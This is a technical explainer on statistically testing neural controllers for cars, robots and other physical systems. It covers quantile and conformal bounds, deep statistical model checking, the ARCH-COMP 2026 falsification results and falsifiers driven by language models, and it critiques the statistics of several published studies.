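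If the lowest gap margin in 299 approaches is 0.4 metres, the testers can state with 95% confidence that at least 99% of approaches keep a margin of 0.4 metres or more. If they had recorded only whether each approach passed or failed, they could claim only a margin of zero or more.

The lowest score varies a good deal between campaigns, so a higher rank is better when there are more runs. With 1,000 runs, the fifth-lowest score is a 95% lower limit on the 1% quantile, because the chance that fewer than five runs fall at or below that quantile is about 3%. The testers must also fix the rank in advance. For the hospital robot's 2.5% quantile, this method would have used roughly the 125th-lowest score instead of the sixth-lowest.

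### Why means are unsafe without limits

The textbook confidence interval for a mean relies on the same bell-curve approximation as the Wald interval. Budde and colleagues tried it on a model that produces the value 1,000 with probability 1 in 1,000 and otherwise 0, so the true mean is 1. With 500 runs per campaign, the nominal 95% interval contained the true mean in only about 39% of campaigns. In about 61% of campaigns, no run produced 1,000, so the interval shrank to the single point 0.

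A controller may almost always stay within its limits but very rarely lose control, producing a robustness value thousands below zero. Unless the testers know how low the values can go, no number of runs can rule out an outcome that is too rare to have appeared but bad enough to dominate the mean.

The error is usually smaller on ordinary models. For each of 44 benchmark cases, Budde and colleagues ran 5,000 campaigns of 1,000 runs. The share of textbook intervals that contained the true mean was significantly below 95% in 10 cases, and the lowest was 90.8%. When they instead stopped each campaign as soon as the interval was narrow enough, the lowest share was 72.3%.

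The problem goes away if the score has known limits. Suppose the gap never exceeds 100 metres, so the margin lies between −2 and 98, and suppose 1,000 runs of controller B match its true percentages exactly. Hoeffding's inequality, the general form of the Okamoto bound, multiplies the half-width of 0.043 by the range of 100, giving 4.3 metres. The 95% interval for the mean then runs from −1.4 to 7.2 metres.

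The DKW band puts the mean margin between 2.65 and 7.1 metres. For the lower limit, the program moves the highest-scoring 4.3% of runs down to −2 metres and recomputes the mean. For the upper limit, it moves the lowest-scoring 4.3% up to 98. The lower limit is tight because normal stops are only 5 metres above the worst possible margin. A safety test mainly needs this lower limit, which does not depend on the figure of 98. The margin for the speed clause can't exceed 0.5 metres per second, but it has no lower limit unless the testers know the car's top speed. Without that speed, they can put only an upper limit on the mean.

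*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) showed how to estimate the value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk of robustness values from recorded runs. In *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025), Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues used the DKW band to add quantiles and tail averages to MODES, a general SMC tool. They knew of no earlier SMC tool that estimated anything other than means, which include probabilities. All the intervals come from a single band, so they hold simultaneously without dividing the error allowance among them.

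Unlike means and tail averages, quantiles can be estimated without knowing the limits of the score. In one of the test models, a control system with 8,548 states, MODES could not establish a lower limit on the values, so it returned an interval for the 30% quantile but none for the mean or the tail average. The formulas for tail averages also assume that values are never negative, so for the gap margin, testers can add 2 metres to every score and subtract 2 metres from the result.

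Quantiles are hard to estimate precisely where the distribution jumps. Controller A's 3% quantile is −0.1 metres, but its 3.1% quantile is 0.2 metres. A sound method has to allow for a violation probability slightly below 3%, so its upper limit on the 3% quantile will normally stay at 0.2 metres, even after a million runs.

Estimating a tail average precisely takes many runs. If 1,000 runs of controller B again match its true percentages, the 95% interval for the average of the worst 5% is −2 to 3 metres, which covers everything from a collision to a normal stop. With 100,000 runs, the interval narrows to −0.13 to 0.73 metres, so the testers still don't know whether the average is positive.

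### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a bound on the score of the next run rather than on a property of the distribution. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution or about how the controller works. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use for systems with learned components.

Suppose testers have scored *K* runs and are about to draw another from the same test distribution. Leaving ties aside, the new run is equally likely to take any of the *K* + 1 places in the ranking of all the scores. The probability that it scores below the *j*-th lowest of the finished runs is therefore *j*/(*K* + 1). To keep this at or below δ, the testers choose the largest whole number *j* that does not exceed (*K* + 1)δ. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, *j* is 50, so the next run has at least a 95% probability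 of scoring at least as high as the 50th-lowest. The testers need at least 19 runs at this level, because with fewer, *j* would be 0.

The 95% is an average over campaigns as well as over the next run. After a particular campaign, the share of future runs that score above the limit is fixed but unknown, and it may be less than 95%. If the scores have a continuous distribution, this share varies between campaigns according to a beta distribution, here with parameters 951 and 50. It lies between about 93.6% and 96.3% in 95% of campaigns, and below 95% in nearly half of them. The share varies much more with the minimum of 19 runs. In 14% of such campaigns, more than a tenth of future runs would score below the limit.

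A confidence limit is stricter because it must be low enough that, in 95% of campaigns, at least 95% of future runs score above it. With 1,000 runs, this means using the 39th-lowest score instead of the 50th-lowest. Lindemann and colleagues describe versions of conformal prediction that give this stronger guarantee, which they call calibration-conditional. The simplest adds a safety term, √(ln(1/β)/(2*K*)), to the required level of 1 − δ, where β is the permitted share of bad campaigns. With β = 0.05, it gives the 11th-lowest score, which is more cautious than necessary. A version based directly on the beta distribution gives the 39th-lowest, as the single-quantile method does.

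The guarantees differ most in the number of runs they require. In each row below, the limit is the lowest score observed:

| Guarantee | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| The next run reaches the limit with 99% probability, averaged over campaigns | 99 |
| With 95% confidence, at least 99% of runs reach the limit | 299 |
| The same, with limits on all other quantiles at the same time | 18,445 |

A manufacturer that will sell a million cars with the same controller needs a confidence statement, because all of them depend on a single test campaign. The weaker guarantee suits repeated predictions better. For example, *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) uses it during a run to bound the error in a forecast of the run's final robustness value. Both guarantees rely on an argument from ranks, which fails if the new run comes from different conditions than the earlier runs, so other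 methods are needed in that case.

### Limits that depend on the starting conditions

A single limit for all approaches is less useful when some starting conditions are much harder than others. In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020), Fan, Qin and colleagues therefore predict the score from the starting conditions. They simulate a set of randomly drawn starts, score each run, and use half of the results to train a surrogate model, a formula or small network that quickly estimates the score without a simulation. They then measure the surrogate's errors on the other half and apply the conformal rule to those errors. This gives a distance *d* such that the true score of a new run lies within *d* of the prediction with at least 95% probability. A poor surrogate produces a larger *d*, but the guarantee still holds.

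To judge a whole region of starting conditions, the program finds the surrogate's lowest prediction in that region. If that prediction is greater than *d*, the program labels the region safe, meaning a run drawn from it passes with at least 95% probability. If the highest prediction is less than −*d*, it labels the region unsafe. Otherwise it divides the region and starts again with new simulations.

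The program divided the mountain car's starting positions and speeds into 364 regions. In this standard problem, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The program labelled 88.7% of the area safe and the rest unsafe. For an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, it labelled 3.9% safe and 96.1% unsafe. The unsafe figures are harder to interpret than the safe ones. If a region was too small to divide further, the program marked it unsafe after finding a single failing run, so most runs in that region may pass.

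Fan and colleagues also write that their method can potentially provide the required guarantee with any number of samples. Under the conformal rule, this is true only if an infinitely wide interval counts. For a glucose-control model, they list only 10 simulations per region. If the program used half of them for training, as their algorithm prescribes, five errors remained. In that case, the rule requires the sixth-smallest error at the 95% level, but there are only five, so no finite *d* exists and the regions labelled safe in that model do not have the stated guarantee. The other case studies used 100 simulations per region, which is enough.

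A more general weakness is that the 95% figure applies only to a region chosen before its simulations are run, whereas the program examines hundreds of regions and labels those with positive intervals as safe. Testers can address this with fresh runs, as they would after picking the best of 20 networks. If they draw 59 new starts from the combined safe area and all 59 runs pass, they can state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs from that area satisfy the specification.

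## What was found when neural controllers were tested this way

A neural network alone does not produce runs that testers can sample. The braking network turns a gap and a speed into a brake force, but something else has to turn that force into the next gap and speed.

### From decision process to Markov chain

The system being controlled is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions available in each state, and a probability distribution *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) over the next state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*. For the braking car, a state is a gap and a speed, an action is a brake force, and the randomness comes from the road's grip. The MDP does not specify how actions are chosen, so it does not determine how often the car keeps its distance. An exact checker can compute only the highest and lowest probabilities of keeping that distance over all possible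 ways of choosing actions.

A trained network with frozen weights makes the choice. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, treat the network as a function π that receives a state and returns an action. Putting π(*s*) in place of *a* gives

$$P(s'\mid s)=T\big(s'\mid s,\pi(s)\big).$$

The result is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. To draw a run, the program repeatedly gets an action from the network and draws the next state, without using the network's internals. The satisfaction probability is now a single number that sampling can estimate.

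Some networks return a probability for each action and draw an action at random using those probabilities. The chain then uses the average of *T* over the actions, weighted by their probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) covers this case with exact checking instead of sampling.

A network may also choose an action that the model doesn't allow in the current state. Gros and colleagues move such a run into an extra state that it can never leave, rather than falling back on the network's next-best action, which would hide a defect. The run then never reaches its goal, but it never crashes either, so a specification that only forbids crashes would count it as a pass.

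Before this work, SMC tools usually resolved open choices by picking an action at random. On Gros and colleagues' driving task, choosing at random reaches the goal with probability below 0.1 from almost everywhere, and that figure doesn't measure how well a trained driver performs.

### What breaks the reduction

The formula above does not hold if a network also uses earlier readings, because the same gap and speed can then lead to different brake forces. Counting the network's memory as part of the state fixes this. Sampling then works as before, provided the program clears the memory before each run.

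Free choices by other agents are harder to handle. If it is unknown how often the driver ahead will roll backwards, the model is still an MDP, because the network fixes only its own car's choices. Suppose the car passes 99% of runs when the driver stays put and 80% when the driver rolls back. Testers can report both figures, or assume how often the driver rolls back and report a weighted average. If the driver can choose again at every moment, two figures are not enough, and finding the worst case requires a search.

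If a network keeps learning during testing, later runs come from a different chain than earlier ones. If the pass probability climbs steadily from 0.90 to 0.98 over 1,000 runs, the estimate will be close to 0.94, which is wrong for the network that the engineers will install. Training programs also make a network explore by trying random actions. Testers have to switch this off unless the finished controller will do the same.

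### Three controllers and their formulas

Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested three neural controllers in simulation. One drove the mountain car, one made a two-legged robot walk, and one held a magnet at a changing target height. The only randomness was in the starting position and speed or, for the magnet, in the target. The magnet's controller used delayed readings, so it had a memory of the kind just described.

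The three requirements, each with a probability threshold 1 − ε, were

$$\begin{aligned}
&P\big(\mathbf F_{[0,\delta]}(x>0.6)\big)>1-\varepsilon,\\
&P\big(\mathbf F_{[0,5]}(x>\delta)\wedge\mathbf G_{[0,5]}(\neg\eta_1\wedge\neg\eta_2\wedge\neg\eta_3)\big)>1-\varepsilon,\\
&P\big(\mathbf G_{[0,5]}(\text{IAE}<\delta)\big)>1-\varepsilon.
\end{aligned}$$

The mountain car must reach the hilltop at position 0.6 within δ seconds. The robot must walk past position δ within 5 seconds without drifting sideways (η₁), falling (η₂) or tilting by more than 45 degrees (η₃). The magnet's accumulated tracking error, IAE, must stay below δ.

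After each batch of runs, the program compared the share of passes with the threshold. It then used Clopper-Pearson probabilities to bound the chance of such a result if the true value were on the other side, and stopped once this was below a chosen level α of 0.01 or 0.05. Zarei and colleagues repeated every campaign 100 times. Combining their verdicts for three thresholds per requirement gives these ranges:

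| Requirement | Satisfaction probability | Average runs per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 4 seconds | below 0.3 | 2 to 34 |
| Mountain car, 7 seconds | 0.3 to 0.6 | 4 to 120 |
| Mountain car, 10 seconds | 0.6 to 0.9 | 4 to 160 |
| Robot, position 2.4 | 0.88 to 0.98 | 7 to 74 |
| Robot, position 3.0 | 0.80 to 0.88 | 7 to 160 |
| Magnet, error below 1.00 | below 0.5 | 3 to 16 |
| Magnet, error below 1.05 | below 0.5 | 3 to 36 |
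| Magnet, error below 1.10 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 7 to 330 |

The ranges depend on how one reads the printed answers, which are only "True" or "False". For the mountain car, "True" has to mean that the probability is below the threshold, because otherwise the car would reach the top less often in 10 seconds than in 4. But the paper's text gives the 10-second answer the opposite meaning, success with a probability above 0.9. The robot's figures are also doubtful. At α = 0.05, the program reportedly needed 6.7 runs on average to conclude that the probability was above 0.80, but the paper's formula requires at least 14 runs, even if every run passes.

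The stopping rule also has the same flaw as recomputing a Clopper-Pearson interval until it is narrow enough. If the program checks after every run, with a threshold of 0.9, α = 0.05 and a controller just below the threshold, it wrongly accepts the controller at one of its first two chances to stop in 7% of campaigns. This contradicts the theorem that Zarei and colleagues state for their method. In their experiments, the error rate reached 8% at α = 0.05 for the magnet. That case took the most runs, so it was probably the closest to the threshold, but 8 wrong verdicts in 100 could also be chance.

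The study does show that the size of the network hardly matters to the method. The robot's controller had two layers of 400 neurons, too large for Verisig, an exact verification tool of the time. The run counts were low because most thresholds were far from the true values. Two failures in a row are enough to conclude that a probability is below 0.9, whereas showing that one is above 0.999 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

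### Racetrack: one campaign for every starting position

Gros and colleagues used Racetrack, a simplified driving task in which a car on a grid must reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step the car can change its speed by at most one unit along each axis, which gives nine actions. There is a 20% chance that the action has no effect, as if the road were slippery. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The study extends *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, the group's 2020 paper, which introduced the method.

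Instead of one pass rate for the whole task, they estimated a separate probability for each cell of the map, with the car starting there at rest. Each estimate had a permitted error of 0.01 at 95% confidence. Drawing the results as a heat map avoids having to decide how often the car starts in each cell. The confidence applies to each cell separately, so up to one cell in twenty may be off by more than 0.01. That matters little when the differences are as large as these:

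| Map | Crash probability |
|---|---|
| Barto-small | mostly below 0.1, higher in the left turn before the goal |
| Barto-big | above 0.5 over significant parts of the map |
| Ring | above 0.5 over significant parts of the map |

The crash probability generally rose with the distance from the goal line. These were the networks with the highest training scores.

A network may crash often because it drives badly or because the road is too slippery for any driver to avoid crashing. To tell which, Gros and colleagues raised the chance of a failed action to 50% on the Barto-big track and used an exact model checker to compute the highest probability of reaching the goal that any driver could achieve. Even the best driver could not always reach the goal. The network matched it only near the goal line and did much worse elsewhere. The network had trained with a 20% chance of failure, while the best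 driver was computed for 50%, so the gap reflects both poor driving and unfamiliar conditions. The comparison also requires a model small enough for exact checking, so it cannot be made for most systems that need SMC.

Two problems did not show up in the training score. As training on Barto-big went from 70,000 to 90,000 episodes, the average training score and the overall goal probability both rose slightly, but the goal probability fell below 0.25 in an area near the start of the track. On Ring, a network that always began training at the starting line happened to find the lower route first and never learned the upper part of the map.

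Networks that nearly always crashed or nearly always arrived needed few test runs, while those in between needed the most. The program used the results so far to decide when to stop, so its true coverage may be below 95%. A simple hand-written controller needed more runs than the neural one because it drove more riskily.

To see how the method scales, Gros and colleagues divided each cell of Barto-big into up to 25 smaller ones, which raised the number of states to almost 150 million. The number of runs per starting cell hardly changed, but each run took more steps, so the time per cell grew in proportion to the map's size. Testing every cell still took a lot of computation, and the whole scaling study used 158,377 processing hours.

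With an error of 0.01, these heat maps can reveal a crash probability of 0.5, but they can't distinguish a car that crashes once in 200 runs from one that crashes once in 20,000. They are therefore more useful for finding bad controllers than for approving good ones.

### Using the checks during training

If a heat map shows where a network is weak, a training program can spend more time there. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) describes how the same group did this. After every 10,000 training episodes, the program estimated the network's performance *E* from each starting region and then chose the starts of new episodes with probabilities proportional to

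$$(1-E+0.2)\times\text{original starting probability}.$$

If two regions were equally likely at first, a region with a goal probability of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.9 and a region with a goal probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.3, so training starts three times as often in the weaker region. The constant 0.2 ensures that the program never stops training in any region, because the network could then forget what it had learned there. A second version kept the starting probabilities unchanged but replayed stored experience from weak regions more often.

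The variance of the score across starting cells fell by up to about 40%, most clearly on a maze with long, narrow passages. On Barto-big, whose layout is simpler, the goal probability did not improve. Actor-critic methods, another family of training algorithms, still performed poorly with the extra checks. The published comparisons use the best of several training attempts, so a single attempt may do worse.

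The method needs many possible starting points. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement by restarting episodes from states the network had already visited. They also focused training on the states with the largest estimated gap between current and achievable performance, to avoid spending time on states where no policy can do well. On one Racetrack map, their method reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Go-Explore, an established exploration method, and 0.5 for standard training. The averages in the main comparison exclude training runs that never found the goal.

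These checks become part of the training, so the finished network still needs a final test on fresh runs.

### PyDSMC and the trouble with training curves

The Racetrack tool treats the network as a black box, but it requires a formal model of the environment that a program can execute, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes. Most tasks in machine learning exist only as simulators. *PyDSMC* (2025), by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, presented a tool that works with any simulator that follows Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for such tasks.

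Gros and colleagues used statistical model checking to examine the common habit of judging a network by its training curve, the average score during training. After each training step, they paused and measured the network in separate runs without exploration. On the tasks they show, the training curve mostly lay outside the confidence interval of the separate measurement. The curve also peaked at the wrong time, so anyone who picked the network at the peak would have installed one well below the best available. The curve was inaccurate because the network keeps changing while the program collects scores and some of the network's actions are random, which also breaks the reduction to a Markov chain. Gros and colleagues did find a few cases in which the curve was accurate, after looking for them specifically.

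Measuring several properties at once also explained some scores. In a grid task with moving obstacles, one network reached the goal in 49% of runs and had no recorded collisions. Its runs were long, so it evidently often stood still until time ran out. In a driving task, another network reached the goal in 84% of runs and crashed in 8%, so it would have scored 92% under a specification that only forbade crashes.

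PyDSMC offers Clopper-Pearson intervals and other sound methods, but its default is the unsound textbook interval, so the published interval for the probability that the mountain car reaches its goal is 1.0 to 1.0. The true failure rate must be tiny here, because the test continued for 80,000 runs to measure other properties. But a user who measured only this property would have stopped after the first 1,000 runs with the same interval. The mountain car of Zarei and colleagues did far worse, but it had a different network and starting conditions, and much less time.

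### Predicting long drives from short ones

All of these studies need new runs whenever the task changes. If testers have run a car a thousand times through an intersection and a thousand times round a roundabout, they must start again to test a route with both. In October 2026 Pomalapally and colleagues proposed reusing runs on short pieces of road. They simulated a straight, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve separately, then used the results to calculate pass rates for longer routes that combine them.

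Two things carry over from one piece to the next. The first is how close the car is to breaking the rule. Under the rule against more than three consecutive slow steps, a car that leaves the straight after two slow steps can take only one more in a row in the intersection. A small automaton counts the slow steps, and the program records the probability that the automaton is in each state at the end of each piece.

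The second is the car's speed and position when it reaches the intersection. Testers choose these in the separate intersection runs, but on the real route they depend on what happened on the straight. The program corrects for this by reweighting the separate runs. Suppose 20% of the separate runs start fast, but 60% of cars arrive fast from the straight. Each fast run then counts three times and each slow run counts half. If 70% of fast runs and 95% of slow runs pass, the plain average pass rate is 90% and the reweighted one is 80%.

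For a straight S followed by an intersection X, the probability of ending in automaton state *q*′ is

$$\mu_{S\to X}(q')=\sum_q\mu_S(q)\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\{\text{run } i \text{ leads from } q \text{ to } q'\}\,\frac{o_{S,q}(x_i)}{\iota_X(x_i)},$$

where *x*ᵢ is the starting state of intersection run *i*, ι_X is the density from which testers drew the starts, and *o*_{S,q} is the density of cars that leave the straight in automaton state *q*. The program estimates both densities from the runs. (The published formula divides by the number of runs that end in *q*′ rather than by all *N*, which can't be what the program does.) The calculation is valid only if the controller and the environment have no memory beyond the recorded state. Ordinary SMC can tolerate hidden memory as long as each run starts afresh, but this method can't, because it joins runs in the middle.

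Pomalapally and colleagues tested the neural driver supplied with the MetaDrive simulator on seven routes and four rules, which gave 28 pairs. For each pair, they compared the calculated pass rate with the rate measured in 1,000 complete drives. The average difference was 0.039, and 20 of the 28 pairs agreed to within 0.05. Two ordinary samples of 1,000 runs would differ by more than 0.05 less than 3% of the time, so ordinary sampling error is unlikely to explain all eight larger differences. Reweighting also adds some noise, however.

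The direction of the errors matters more for safety. On the five routes with a fixed order, the calculated pass rate was higher than the rate from complete drives for nine of the ten combinations of route and safety rule. The estimates share the same short runs, so the nine results are not independent. Still, a method that tends to overestimate the pass rate needs to be checked against complete drives before anyone relies on it.

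The largest error, 0.116, was for a rule that required the car to hold a large steering angle for three consecutive steps at some point on a route with a straight followed by a curve, an intersection and a roundabout in random order. The complete drives gave 0.310, and the calculation gave 0.426. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute the error to poor overlap between the conditions in which cars left one piece of the route and the conditions in which the separate runs of the next piece began. Reweighting can give rare starting conditions more influence but can't add ones that never occurred. They recommend widely varying the starting speeds and headings of the short runs.

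With 15 minutes of simulation per pair, reusing short runs gave the method 14.6 times as many runs on average. Its estimates were within 0.029 of its own 1,000-run results, compared with 0.039 for complete drives. When both methods had the same total simulation time, the advantage disappeared (0.038 and 0.039), so the gain comes from using the same runs for many routes. These figures measure how quickly each method's estimates settle, not how accurate they are, since a biased method can settle quickly on a wrong value.

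One of the baselines also looks wrong. An hour of complete drives on the random-order route produced 76 runs, with a pass rate of 0.513 for a rule about speed changes. The pass rate over 1,000 runs was 0.325. A gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute this to the small number of runs, but the time-limited drives must have differed in some other way too.

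### Pass rates without margins

With two exceptions, these experiments do not report robustness values. Zarei and colleagues wrote their requirements in STL but recorded only whether each run satisfied them, as a 0 or a 1. The Racetrack studies report probabilities and training scores. A training score does not measure how far a run is from violating or meeting the specification, because it combines speed of arrival with penalties that engineers chose to make learning work. PyDSMC can average any number that a user computes from a run, but its published examples do not include a robustness value. The exceptions are the surrogate models of Fan and colleagues and a study of a racing car and an underwater vehicle, which also covers changed conditions.

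The Racetrack heat maps therefore can't separate a network that passes every wall with three cells to spare from one that always scrapes past.

Testers could add margins with few or no new simulations. If every "not" in a formula applies directly to a predicate, subtracting *m* from each predicate's margin lowers the robustness value by exactly *m*. The share of runs with a robustness value above *m* is therefore the pass rate for a tightened specification, and any of these tools can compute it from stored signals. Pomalapally and colleagues could recheck their short runs against several speed thresholds to estimate the whole robustness distribution for a route the car has never driven. Testers would have to divide the error allowance among the thresholds or use a band that covers them all.

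The mountain car's position can't exceed the threshold of 0.6, so the robustness value could never be positive, and the specification would need rewriting first. The time left before the deadline would be a more useful margin.

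## Searching for violations and estimating rare failures

A car that violates its specification once in 100,000 approaches has about a 95% chance of passing 5,000 random runs, so testers usually have to search for such a failure. Robustness values can guide the search, because conditions that led to a value of 0.1 are usually a better starting point than conditions that led to a value of 3.

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most probable one, and estimating the probability of failure. They call the first task falsification.

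### Lowering the score until it is negative

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a standard example, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The car starts at rest, and its speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The inputs are the throttle and brake positions over 50 seconds.

A program can't search through all possible curves, so it first describes each curve with a few numbers. Here it sets the throttle at seven evenly spaced moments and the brake at three, and interpolates between them, so each candidate input is a list of ten numbers. The program simulates the car with that input and computes the robustness value, which is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds. An optimiser uses the robustness values so far to choose the next list, and the search ends when a value falls below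 zero.

With full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within the window and scores 0.42. The throttle is already closing when the window ends, because the third moment is at about second 17 and the fourth at second 25. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 and scores −0.21, which is a violation. A car that never moved would score 120. A pass-or-fail verdict would be the same for the stationary car and the car that reached 119.6, so it would give the optimiser no basis for continuing the search from the faster run.

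Most optimisers for this task do not use gradients, because the simulator is a black box and the score, which contains minimums and maximums, is not smooth. Some make random changes to the best input so far. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores, then tries an input where the model predicts a low score or is very uncertain. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) notes that purely local searches often get trapped, because every small change to a non-violating input can raise the score even if a violation exists elsewhere.

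How the inputs are described also limits what a search can find. If the car fails only when the driver taps the brake for half a second, a search that uses three brake settings spread over 50 seconds can't find that failure.

An optimiser may find a violation that would almost never happen, such as one in which every distance reading is 5 metres too high for 10 seconds. Corso and colleagues describe an objective for finding the most probable failure. The optimiser minimises a value that equals the robustness value if the run passes and the negative of the probability density of the conditions if it fails. After finding a first failure, it therefore moves towards more probable ones. The most probable failure does not give the overall probability of failure, because thousands of less probable failures may together contribute more to it.

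### An unsuccessful search

If 1,500 random runs contain no violation, testers can state with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 0.2%. They can't claim this for 1,500 runs chosen by an optimiser, because those runs are not independent draws from the test distribution. The optimiser may have chosen 1,400 of them from one small part of the input space. Pedrielli and colleagues point out that falsification is fast because it concentrates runs where violations seem likely, and that it offers no guarantee for the same reason.

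The remedy is to keep random runs separate from those chosen by an optimiser. If testers draw 1,000 random runs and an optimiser chooses 500 more, the zero-failure bound applies only to the first 1,000. A violation among the other 500 proves that the controller can fail but does not show how often.

### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test and verify systems with physical dynamics. Eight tools took part in its 2026 falsification category (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). Each had ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The organisers also included uniform random sampling, which ignores robustness values.

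Inputs were either free, meaning each team chose how to describe the curves within broad rules, or fixed, meaning the organisers prescribed the format.

One benchmark is a neural network that moves a levitating magnet to a changing target position. If the magnet is too far from the target, it must come close within 2 seconds and stay close for one second. At a target of 2, "close" means within 0.065. A variant widens this to 0.085, which makes violations rarer. Another variant combines three requirements on the position in the first 3 seconds. The table gives the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those trials. A dash means there is no result.

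| Requirement and inputs | Random | ForeSee | ConBO-LS | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, free | 10 (39) | 10 (73) | 10 (367) | – |
| Magnet, fixed | 10 (277) | 10 (127) | 10 (76) | 10 (158) |
| Wider tolerance, free | – | 9 (326) | 0 | – |
| Wider tolerance, fixed | – | 5 (809) | 0 | 10 (170) |
| Three requirements, fixed | 8 (457) | 0 | 10 (144) | – |

ForeSee avoids masking by scoring one clause of the formula at a time. ConBO-LS is a form of Bayesian optimisation, and GLLMPro gets inputs from a language model. ConBO-LS was at a disadvantage because it divided its 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements instead of using 1,500 for each.

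Random sampling found violations of the basic magnet requirement faster than either guided tool in the table when inputs were free, but it was the slowest when they were fixed. Free inputs let the target jump every 3 seconds, while fixed inputs allow only two jumps in 40 seconds. Each jump is another chance for the magnet to settle too late, so violations with free inputs were probably common enough that guidance hardly mattered. The teams' different input descriptions also affected the results, so this row does not compare search algorithms alone.

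On the three combined requirements, random sampling succeeded in eight of ten trials and ForeSee in none of its ten, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Random sampling also did well on several requirements for the automatic transmission. With fixed inputs, it found a violation of one of them after 1.5 simulations on average. On another, which limits the vehicle's speed in the first 8 seconds if the engine speed stays low, it succeeded in all ten trials, compared with six for ConBO-LS and four for ARIsTEO, a tool that searches a fast approximation of the simulator.

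In two cases, only one tool succeeded. ForeSee violated the magnet's wider tolerance with free inputs. ATheNA succeeded in three trials on a synthetic benchmark, a model trained on traces that satisfy a given formula. ATheNA combines the robustness value with goals that engineers write by hand. For this benchmark, its team had studied the model and set the program to make the first input as large as possible, so the result depends partly on human knowledge of the system.

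In 2026, no participating tool found a violation of the requirement for a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, but this did not show that the controller was safe. A year earlier, FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, had found violations of the same requirement with free inputs in all ten trials, after 45 simulations on average.

### Violations that did not survive a second check

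The teams ran the tools on their own machines and submitted the inputs they believed caused violations. Khandait then reran these inputs on a separate validation platform, which did not confirm all of them.

Some of the violations FalCAuN reported were false because the tool evaluates formulas only at discrete moments and can miss a required event that happens between two of them. On an engine benchmark that required the throttle angle to stay below 61.2 degrees, ARIsTEO's inputs met the limit, but the required file format rounded them to exactly 61.2, so the validator rejected them.

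The validator also did not confirm the magnet violations reported by ARIsTEO and ATheNA, so the table above leaves those tools out. Several other results, including the random-sampling results for the magnet, have no validation, either because the platform did not support the benchmark or because of technical problems.

Anyone with the simulator can easily check a claimed violation by rerunning a single input. Testers should do this with a finer time step, and compute the robustness value with a separate program, before they try to repair the controller.

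### Language models that propose inputs

GLLMPro gives a language model the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the scores of earlier runs. The model returns up to eight new inputs at a time. A filter removes any that are malformed, out of range or already tested, and the simulator runs the rest. For the competition, the team used GPT-5 from August 2025 at a low reasoning setting.

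In tests of the speed limit of 120 with fixed inputs, GLLMPro found a violation on its first simulation in all ten trials, while random sampling found none in 15,000 simulations. A violation requires nearly full throttle for most of the 20 seconds, which random settings rarely produce. Someone who reads the words "throttle" and "speed" would try high throttle first. The 15,000 random simulations without a violation support a 95% upper limit of 0.02% on the share of inputs that cause one, which is consistent with GLLMPro's finding.

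Names helped less when the answer was not obvious. On a requirement about when the transmission may leave fourth gear, GLLMPro needed 161 simulations on average, compared with 48 for random sampling. On a requirement for five cars driving in a line, GLLMPro succeeded in seven of ten trials, after an average of 251 simulations, while random sampling succeeded in all ten after an average of 37. The difference in success rates could be due to chance, but the difference in speed is large.

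Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, which proposes one input at a time. It also shows the language model the simulated output signals and the moment that determined the robustness value. If the car's speed peaked at second 20, for example, the model can infer that the throttle after that moment did not affect the result. On 14 of 21 competition requirements, LLM-Falsifier needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools, and on six it typically found a violation in the first simulation.

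These benchmarks have been public for years, so a language model may have learned about them in training. Testers can't assume the same speed on a new controller whose weaknesses nobody has described. A fair trial would use an unpublished system and compare results with meaningful and arbitrary signal names.

### Part-X and its bounds

Part-X estimates the falsification volume, the share of the input space that leads to violations, so that a search can be informative even if it finds none. The falsification volume equals the violation probability only if the test distribution is uniform over the input space.

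The program starts with the whole input space as one box and simulates some inputs from it. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at untested inputs and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The program labels the box satisfying if the lowest plausible score in it is above zero, and violating if the highest is below zero. Otherwise it splits the box into smaller ones and repeats the procedure, aiming some of the new simulations at low scores. It can reverse a label if later runs contradict it.

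Because each box has its own model, a sudden jump in the score in one box does not distort the predictions in the others. But the bounds depend on how good the models are. Pedrielli and colleagues assume that the system is deterministic and that the score is locally continuous, and the labels rely on the Gaussian process's predictions.

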